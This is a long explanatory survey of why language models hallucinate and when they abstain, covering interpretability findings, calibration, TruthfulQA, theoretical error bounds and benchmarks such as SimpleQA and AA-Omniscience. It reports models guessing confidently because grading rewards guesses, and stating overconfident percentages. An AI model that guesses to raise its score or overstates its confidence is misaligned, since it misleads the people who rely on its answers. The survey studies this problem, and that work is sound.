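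- With the "known" feature strengthened, it declined slightly less often. It normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but now it invented an answer.

Strengthening a feature meant changing the model's internal numbers by a very large amount, so the result shows only that the feature can produce a refusal. The effect of removing the feature is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

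The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the subject's name, which is how the model normally retrieves the requested fact. The features came from the base model, so they existed before anyone trained the assistant to decline. Post-training apparently connected this existing signal to refusal.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this account, features that lead to "I can't answer" are on by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because nothing suppressed the default. But when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he had not written. Recognizing his name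 seems to have suppressed the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

This explains one kind of confident error well. Familiarity with a subject is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it, and it is least reliable when the subject is well known but the detail the user asks about is obscure.

### How well the signals work in practice

A user can most easily gauge a model's confidence by asking for it as a percentage, but the percentages models give tend to be too high. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) found this in OpenAI and Anthropic models, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found overconfidence.

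A developer can do better by reading P(True) and adjusting it on questions with known answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The system showed an answer only if the adjusted P(True) exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. They compared this filter with a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right.

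| On TriviaQA, average over both thresholds | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors, so the answers contained usable information that the filter had missed. Exact match probably overstates both error rates, but a partial human review supported the comparison.

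On Natural Questions, the selector beat the filter but did worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, for example, a right answer scored 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85 and an abstention scored 0, so a system needed more than 85% of its answers to be right to score above zero. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the selector only on trivia. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with unfamiliar tasks four years earlier, and Kamath and colleagues had it with a BERT reader in 2020.

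Much less of this information appears in the text of an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured whether responses expressed uncertainty about questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. On 100 questions, GPT-4 had an F1 of 75.5 at identifying the unanswerable ones, compared with an average of 84.9 for two human volunteers. Models trained to follow instructions did better than their base models, so post-training can improve how a model expresses uncertainty even as it makes the probabilities less accurate. However, these questions can be recognized by their subject, unlike ordinary questions whose answers the model happens not to know.

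Chatbots seldom admit ignorance on practical questions. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on questions about UK public services in 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models attempted every question and rarely admitted to not knowing. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false news claims. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, so users no longer got refusals that told them to look elsewhere. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and by subtraction, the share that answered without repeating one rose from 51% to 65%.

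### What readers see

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers with explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved.

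Surveys suggest that many people trust chatbots a good deal. Status-Q (2025), a technology blog, quotes BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 43% of people who used AI every day to find facts rated its trustworthiness at 6 or more out of 10, the same share as for broadsheet newspapers. The one in nine in the title said they had never seen AI hallucinate. Among people who used AI for facts, 35% of those who rarely or never noticed hallucinations rated it that highly, compared with 21% of those who noticed them often. Seeing errors may reduce trust, but people who trust a chatbot may also check it less and so notice fewer errors.

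False details can make an answer more convincing. Over five months from February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was preparing to debunk, and found 39 major errors. ChatGPT, for example, matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage of a fire in Tel Aviv, and named the street, the broadcaster and the date the footage was first posted. Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, so the count doesn't give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and links to posts instead of the images.

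A more systematic test followed in October. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some models also gave materially different answers to the same question on different days, which someone who asks only once cannot see. Repeating a question is a crude version of the sampling step in semantic entropy, although on a live service the answer may also change because of a software update or a new search result.

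Courts have seen some of the clearest consequences. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of legal decisions about filings that contain citations or other material invented by AI, and by November 2025 it had more than 500 entries. It counts only cases in which someone noticed and a court responded, so the number of such filings must be higher.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real and got a yes. Developers measure P(True) with the same kind of question, but they see the probability and can compare it with past results. The lawyer saw only the answer, which would have been the same whether the probability was 51% or 99%.

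## Why training produces confident guesses (2021 onward)

A language model often holds usable information about whether its answer is right, but its written answers reflect little of it. This is partly because of how developers train and grade models. Training text repeats popular mistakes and mentions many facts too rarely for a model to learn them, and most tests give a guess a better expected score than "I don't know".

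### Mistakes copied from people

When researchers asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered "14812" instead of 152,643. A model that had learned more about multiplication from its training text would be less likely to make this mistake. GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Many people mistakenly believe and write this, so a model that predicts human text better is more likely to repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls false answers learned from human text in this way imitative falsehoods, and introduces a benchmark to measure how often models produce them.

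TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. To keep a model from scoring well by evading questions, they also judged whether each answer was informative.

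| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, with the most successful prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

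The mirror example suggests that small models did better partly because they avoided the question. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where evasion isn't possible. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend even though the questions weren't selected based on its failures, so choosing questions that the largest GPT-3 had failed doesn't fully explain the result. The best evidence comes from control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models were more truthful on these.

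These models had learned mainly by predicting text, and the researchers expected other kinds of training to help more than making the models larger would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training has reduced some errors of this type, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators released a corrected version and reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that models scored about the same on both, so earlier models had probably not exploited the flaw much. In a discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the creators acknowledged some mistakes in the benchmark and wrote that they would do various things differently in 2025.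 *Judging by the Cover* offers a cleaned set that keeps only 476 of 790 answer pairs, because the wording of the others helped give away the true answer. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* page still lists the original multiple-choice version as unsaturated, based on 150 models from an older leaderboard, but a high score on that version is weak evidence of truthfulness.

### Facts that appear only once

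Popular mistakes can't explain every confident error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn, and there is no popular myth about the date that the model could have copied.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, work out what to expect from a model whose training text contains no errors. They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from a rule (572 is less than 120,523), from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them. Birthdays are arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one.

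Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people, who each appear several times, and 200 are about people who appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result published in 1953, puts the chance that the next statement is about somebody new at 20%, the share of statements about people who appear only once. If you remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person. The next statement relates to the 1,000 in much the same way as the removed statement relates to the other 999, so its chance of being about somebody new is about the same.

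A model that predicts such text well must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It cannot tell which of 365 dates is right for a new person, so 364 out of 365 of these statements will be false. About 19.9% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong, although all its training text was true. It could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays it had seen, but then it would give zero probability to a fifth of new statements, and training penalizes giving real text a low probability.

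The model in this example gives each date for a new person a probability of 1/365, which is correct, so it isn't overconfident. But the software has to pick one date to produce a sentence, and the sentence doesn't show how unlikely that date was.

In general form, Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√*n*,

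where *n* is the number of training documents. Calibration here concerns how often statements occur in text, and not how often answers are right. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, equally often in real text. The proof rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
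- Each document contains at most one fact, and no document contains a falsehood.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- No unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

Because of the factor of 300, the formula guarantees nothing for birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The formula works better for statements with many variable parts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, because the number of possible falsehoods is enormous.

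### Recognizing a valid answer

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a more general argument that also covers questions, "I don't know" and errors with other causes. It compares writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of recognizing one. The recognition test contains valid statements half the time and random plausible errors the other half. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

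error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), is a mild measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/*E* and how often those statements occur in the training source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a large δ would mean the model could still predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

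For one person whose birthday was not in the training data, *E* is 364 and, leaving abstention aside, *V* is 1. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Because no date is above the cutoff, δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the 364 in 365 chance that a random date is wrong. If the model gives the correct birthday with certainty for four out of five people, the misclassification rate falls to 1/10 and the bound to 19.7%.

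Applied to arbitrary facts with questions, the argument gives a new version of the seen-once bound. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of examples. This version subtracts only 2/364 for birthdays instead of 300/364. It still needs a lot of data. With *s* at 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, 1,000 examples guarantee nothing, a million guarantee an error rate of at least 7.7%, and 100 million guarantee at least 18.0%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can do nearly as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the last case. Training text that includes many examples of "I don't know" does not remove the bound.

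The recognition argument also applies to mistakes unrelated to rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than letters, so it is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### What a test rewards

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever a base model would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers all 100 instead of abstaining on the 40 it doesn't know, it can expect 4 more right answers and 36 wrong ones.

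| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answer | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

Most tests use the first kind of score. When "I don't know" earns no points and an error loses none, guessing is better than abstaining if there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. An unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may still score lower than giving a partly false answer.

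Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found a close real-world match for the table. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

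o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The third row shows that GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained, not because it had learned less. When it was told to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

The 2026 paper argues that such scores influence models because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much of any commercial model's guessing comes from leaderboards. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released a model that gives up some accuracy to avoid errors.

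### The confidence at which answering pays

A penalty for errors changes when a guess is worthwhile. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Moving the second term to the other side gives *p* > *L*(1 − *p*), and collecting the terms in *p* gives

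*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. To set a threshold *t*, the grader solves the same equation for the penalty, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

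In the example with 60 known answers, guessing with a 10% chance of being right lowers the expected score once the penalty for an error exceeds 1/9 of a point. An even smaller penalty changes the ranking of two real models. Based on the SimpleQA figures above, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points.

A grader can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question, as some human exams do, and applying it to established benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. The right penalty for an error depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. If the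 question states the rule, the model doesn't have to infer the penalty.

### New facts and human ratings

Fine-tuning after pretraining may also encourage guesses. Developers often fine-tune a model on example questions and answers, and some of the answers may be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. One possible reason is that the early training teaches the model how to answer, while later training rewards it for producing specific facts it has not learned. If so, the model may learn to answer even when it lacks the information.

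Ratings can have a similar effect. Many developers train assistants on people's preferences between responses, so if raters prefer assured answers to hesitant ones and don't check the facts, training will make assured answers more likely. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues provides only indirect evidence for this. Participants trusted answers with longer explanations more, even when those answers were no more accurate, but they were estimating accuracy rather than choosing responses for training. Kalai and colleagues, however, list several forms of preference training among the methods that have reduced hallucinations.

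Automated graders may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2026 that language models used as judges sometimes accept long but wrong answers, even in mathematics.

### Are such errors inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that grading makes it worse. Two months earlier, Kalai and colleagues had responded to similar claims by arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither provides the answer.

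The counterexample is sound, but the system avoids errors by declining to answer nearly every question. This is consistent with the mathematical result that a model that makes no errors can't also match the distribution of its training text. Other theoretical work that the paper cites similarly concludes that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

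OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, points out that some questions have no available answer, which means accuracy will never reach 100% however large the model is or however well it searches. A model can avoid error on those questions only by abstaining, so no single error is inevitable. But a broadly useful assistant that made no errors would have to judge almost perfectly when to abstain. Existing confidence signals are not nearly that reliable, especially on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

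### Do the bounds describe real models?

The seen-once bound applies to calibrated base models, but most people use post-trained assistants. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, it guarantees little about a model whose probabilities no longer match its training text. GPT-4's calibration error rose after post-training, which Kalai and Vempala consider consistent with their theory that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. They also note that the GPT-4 test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theory.

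The bound also doesn't explain why models have invented many references, one of their best-known errors. Published papers usually appear in several places, such as the author's web page, indexes and other papers' reference lists, so few should count as seen once. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, and another is failure to recall facts that a model has stored. A lower bound allows for such additional errors but can't predict how many there will be.

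*Innovation* (2026) examines the bound's assumptions more closely. If some unseen facts can be much more common than others, its error term grows with the size of the training text, and the bound guarantees nothing once the text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The paper derives new lower bounds to complement the old ones.

Another assumption is that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some new formulas more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that under the original assumptions a model would have almost no chance of stating a fact absent from its training data. They therefore add a set of plausible candidates, each with some intermediate chance of being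 true. If that chance is 10%, a model that proposes such candidates will make, on average, one discovery for every nine false statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, while controlling how many facts appeared only once in the training data. Models trained with more of these facts consistently made more correct predictions of results published after their knowledge cutoffs. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated, as the theory predicts. A high share of facts that appear only once therefore causes errors but also leads a model to propose new statements, some of which are true. Uzunoglu and colleagues also cite simulations by Miao and Kearns (2026), in which hallucination rose with the novelty of the training data, as the original bound predicts.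 These results support the mechanism, but they don't show how much of an assistant's error rate it explains.

### Would different grading be enough?

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four reasoning models. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
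|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score. Stating the rule without the check also helped, most of all for Grok 4. The researchers report that the check also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case they used a different method, picking the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

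The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Poor confidence estimates only partly explain why models guess. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for errors rose, and it remained about as useful for ranking their answers. Yet the models still failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o uses its confidence to decide whether to answer when it is allowed to abstain. When given no threshold, it abstained about half the time at 77% confidence. By the formula above, that threshold would be right if the penalty for an error were about 3.3 points.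 A model can therefore have a reasonable threshold but fail to adjust it when the penalty changes.

Changing the score during training has a more direct effect than changing the instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that rewards influence guessing, but it doesn't show that public leaderboards do too.

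However, a fixed reward teaches a model only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model to follow different stated targets failed because the models didn't distinguish between the targets. Its method produced the first single model that could. Such a model still needs a target, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give one.

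## Measuring wrong answers and refusals separately (2024 onward)

Any single score assumes a particular penalty for errors, but users can apply their own if a test reports right, wrong and declined answers separately. The closed-book tests of 2019 and 2020 did not do this. Under exact match, T5 would have scored 0 for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer such as "confetti".

### SimpleQA

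In SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The people who wrote its short factual questions looked for ones that GPT-4 got wrong. The main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using the same formula that F1 uses for recall and precision. If *c* is the share of right answers and *i* the share of wrong ones, it simplifies to

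F-score = 2*c* ÷ (1 + *c* + *i*).

Applied to the results that Kalai and colleagues reported, this formula gives GPT-5-mini 23.4 out of 100 and o4-mini 20.9. GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, scores only slightly higher, although o4-mini gave far more wrong answers.

A guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-5-mini, that threshold is about 12%. The extra guesses it made when told to guess were right less often than that, so its F-score would have dropped to 22.0, though slightly more accurate guesses would have raised it.

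In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates and dealt with unreliable reference answers, but kept the F-score.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) set a larger penalty in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes rankings. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They wanted facts that people need at work instead of trivia, and the six areas account for 44% of US wages.

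An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other established sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer concerns the document rather than its subject. The researchers also tested models from many laboratories on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

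The model under test gets no documents or tools. The instructions tell it to give only the answer, and to make clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They don't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

A second language model then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8:

| Grade | Example | Symbol for the number of such answers |
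|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | *c* |
| Partly correct: accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 | *p* |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | *i* |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | *a* |

A response that admits ignorance and then names two candidates counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

Three measures follow from these counts. The paper calls the second one the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score.

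Accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 5 partly right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 15. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 60 − 20 = 40. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get fully right. The share of all its answers that are wrong is lower, at 20 ÷ 85, or about 24%.

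The net score subtracts one point for each error, so it favors answering only when a model is more than 50% confident. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), such a penalty suits factual questions because a model should never make up a fact, whereas a coding attempt that might fail can still be useful.

### The first results

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The accuracy and hallucination rates below are published figures, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from them.

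| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

On accuracy alone, GPT-5 would have ranked level with Grok 4 and above both Claude models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because its accuracy was so low.

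Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower. This would be expected if size mainly affects how much a model can recall, while whether it answers depends more on training.

### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised test, version 1.1, on October 27, 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, replaced a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

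Net scores fell by 2 points on average. The median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more. The company says scores are mostly in line with those from the old version but warns against comparing them directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an earlier grading update to this test and several others, in August 2026, had slightly raised scores.

These changes are far too small to explain the rise in the best net score from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later. If anything, removing the easiest questions should have made the rise smaller.

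### Two ways to score well

On November 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) and a net score of 46. These figures are enough to estimate how often each model was wrong.

Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers in 68 − 46 = 22% of its responses. These are part of the 32% that were not correct, so its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%.

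Let *c* and *i* be Carbon's percentages of right and wrong answers. The net score gives *c* − *i* = 54, and the hallucination rate gives *i* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*). Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11*c* = 65, so *c* is about 59% and *i* is about 5%.

The last two rows of this table are hypothetical extremes. Artificial Analysis published the figures in bold, and the rest are calculated from the formulas, with some rounding.

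| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | **54** | **11%** |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **68%** | 22% | 10% | **46** | 69% |
| Declines every question | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Answers every question, 95% right | 95% | 5% | 0% | 90 | 100% |

A model that declines every question has a perfect hallucination rate but is useless, while the last model has the worst possible rate and would top the leaderboard by far. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, went to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and declined nearly all the questions.

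The rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. It makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 67%. This effect may explain part of the difference between Carbon and Fable 5.1, but it doesn't explain most of it, because Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

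When they answered, Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Fable 5.1 about 76%, excluding partly right answers. But overall, Fable 5.1 answered 9 more questions in every 100 correctly than Carbon did. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who acts on answers without checking should prefer Carbon.

The ranking therefore depends on the penalty. Carbon leads by 8 points when each error subtracts 1 point. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point, partly because a model that declined every question would have placed fourth at launch. With that penalty, Fable 5.1 and Carbon would practically tie, at 57 and 56.

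Small differences on this leaderboard don't mean much. With 3,000 questions, each net score has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points either way, due to chance in which questions were included. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place with 48, may not be better than Fable 5.1. The figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which all came out later in November.

### The 4.2% figure

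Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower rate for Carbon than 11%. Voss cites a November 7 update to the benchmark and calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

Six days earlier, the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark's own page was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46, and with a 4% hallucination rate its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Its accuracy could still have been above 45%, as it must have been to match Voss's description. The article most likely attributes Argon's rate to Carbon by mistake, although it is possible that Carbon's results were corrected in early November.

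The article also wrongly treats the figure as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. The rate is a percentage of only the questions the model didn't get right, so even if 4.2% were Carbon's rate, Carbon would have been wrong on less than 2% of all questions.

### What the overall index rewards

Many readers will see only the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of its 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination:

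points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate).

By this formula, Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. A model that declines every question earns 5, a third of the maximum.

The second term discourages guessing. If Fable 5.1 had guessed on every question it declined and got one guess in ten right, its accuracy would have risen by a point, but its hallucination rate would have reached 100% and its contribution would have dropped from 8.4 to 6.9.

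But the formula also gives little credit for some real improvements. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one question in every 100 that it now declines. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise. The net score, by contrast, always rises when a right answer replaces an abstention.

### Repeating and rewording questions

AA-Omniscience presents each question once, in one wording. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on several models and found that the net score hardly changed. Individual answers could still vary between runs, because across thousands of questions the improvements and declines would largely cancel out.

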